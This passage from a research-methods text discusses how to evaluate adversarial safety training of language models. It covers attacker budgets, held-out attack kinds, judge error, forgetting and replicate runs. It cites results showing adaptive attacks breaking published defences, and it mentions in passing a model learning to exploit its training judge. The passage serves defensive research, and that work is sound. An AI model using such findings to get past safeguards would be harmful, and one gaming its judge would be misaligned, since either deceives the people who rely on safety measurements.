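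The ratio is also noisy. With 400 prompts for each model, the 95% range after four rounds is 2.6 to 9.8 for Loop A and 1.4 to 3.8 for Loop B, so the ranges overlap. Researchers should report the difference and the ratio, with error bars for each.

### What to measure after each round

Testing against one kind of held-out attack isn't enough, because the same training can make a model more resistant to one kind and more vulnerable to another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B and a version of it with additional safety training by reinforcement learning. Each attack had ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests. They measured the average computation, in trillions of operations, that an attack had used by the time it had succeeded on half of the requests.

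| Attack | Success before | Success after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Refining a readable prompt | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Optimising text with access to the model's weights | 36% | 67% | never reached half | 189.0 |

The safety training would look like a clear success if tested only on the second attack, and like a failure if tested only on the third. The held-out attacks should therefore be of several kinds, including multi-turn conversations, where the loops described earlier performed worst.

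Fixed attacks become less informative as models improve, so each round also needs a newly trained attacker. Researchers would freeze the defender, train an attacker against it from the same starting point and with the same budget every time, and then test that attacker on new requests. The loop's own attacker is unsuitable because it changes along with the defender. The new attacker should also differ in design from the loop's attacker, because otherwise the full loop would have the advantage of having trained against similar attackers.

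*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much safer a defence can look on a fixed test than against attacks adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. One defence, which trains a model on attacks generated in advance, had an attack success rate of 2% on a standard fixed test and 96% against an automated search. Nasr and colleagues also note that in image recognition, the robustness gained by training against precomputed attacks didn't last. Only training that optimised attacks inside the loop gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used. This favours the full loop over the offline arms but gives little reason to expect the loop's lead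 to extend to new kinds of attack.

Automated attackers also miss attacks that people find. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in an online competition together succeeded in all of them. This doesn't show how one skilled person would compare with the automated search, but people should still attack at least the final model from each arm.

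Researchers disagree about how large the attacker's budget should be. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computation, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive can protect a model even if they eventually succeed. For measuring a trend, cost is more useful. An attacker with no limit might break all five arms and make every gap zero, whereas cost can keep rising. Ehghaghi and colleagues define it as

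$$C_{\tau}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda):\ \hat R(\lambda)\ge\tau\big\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of attempts the attacker may make on each request, $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of requests on which it succeeds, and $\bar C(\lambda)$ is the average computation it uses. The threshold $\tau$ was one half in their study, but strong defenders would need a lower one.

Howe and colleagues plot the compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the compute used for the defender's training, with both axes logarithmic. A slope of one means that doubling both leaves the success rate unchanged. On the spam task, every model they trained had a slope below one, so more training made the models safer, but an attacker could keep up with a smaller proportional increase in compute. At a hypothetical slope of 0.5, quadrupling the training compute would only double the compute needed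 for an attack. The lines moved in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage. Comparing the slopes for the full loop and for offline tuning would directly test whether the gap between them grows.

The judge also needs checking, because its errors can make a model appear to stop improving when it hasn't. Suppose a judge flags every unsafe answer but also 4% of safe ones. For Loop A, it would record failure rates of 42.4%, 23.2%, 13.6%, 8.8% and 6.4%, and the recorded rate would level off at 4% even if the model became perfectly safe. A judge that played no part in training should score every arm, and people should check a random sample of its verdicts from every round. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

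Replaying old attacks and adding new ones of the same kinds would show whether the model is losing earlier defences. The results should be compared with the round in which the model best resisted those attacks. DACE's forgetting statistic instead uses the round in which the attacks had just succeeded.

Over-refusal and general ability also need testing in every round. To compare the arms fairly, researchers could train each with several weights on safety, then compare attack success at the same rate of over-refusal. They could also test whether a lead survives later training for other purposes. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented model. The attack that refines a readable prompt succeeded 42% of the time after supervised training, 75% after DPO and 79% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. This shows that later training can undo earlier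 protection, but it doesn't measure how well offline safety tuning works, because the DPO stage was part of general assistant training.

Finally, each arm needs repeated training runs. Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated every attack with ten random seeds. This gives narrow error bars for the models they tested but doesn't measure how much the results would change if the models were trained again. MAGIC's attack success rates varied by 3.1 points over three runs, more than the gap between loops A and B after four rounds. With three runs per arm, a difference between two arms has to exceed about 2.8 standard errors, rather than the usual 1.96, to be significant at the 5% level, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

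### Which results would settle it

The table gives the results that would support each conclusion, assuming that over-refusal and general ability are the same in both arms.

| Conclusion | Full loop against more fixed data, on held-out attacks | Newly trained attacker | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing gap | the ratio of failures rises each time the budget doubles | its cost rises faster against the loop's model | the trend appears under an independent judge and in repeated runs |
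| Constant lead | both improve, and the ratio stays the same | its cost rises at the same rate against both | the ratio stays the same over several doublings |
| Saturated test | both are near zero or near the judge's error rate | it still succeeds often enough to show differences | a harder held-out test separates the arms again |
| Real ceiling | the loop's failures stay well above zero over several doublings | its success rate no longer falls | people confirm the failures, and other attackers, judges and recipes bring no further gain |

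"Constant" needs to be defined in advance, because the ratio and the difference between two failure rates can't both stay constant while the rates fall. The table uses the ratio, but a developer who cares about the number of harmful answers may prefer the difference.

A flat curve can have causes that are not in the table. If the loop's own attacker rarely succeeds but a newly trained one often does, the attacker has stopped improving and the model still has room to get safer. If the model fails less often on new attacks but more often on old ones, it is losing earlier defences. If only the training judge's scores improve, the model has probably learned to exploit that judge.

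A real ceiling is the hardest of these conclusions to establish, because the plateau could come from anything the developer has kept fixed. Once a loop levels off, researchers can replace one part at a time, starting with the attacker, and continue training from the same model. If failures start falling again with a new attacker or training recipe, the replaced part was the limit. If no replacement helps, the limit is more likely the model itself, though someone may still find a method that gets past it.
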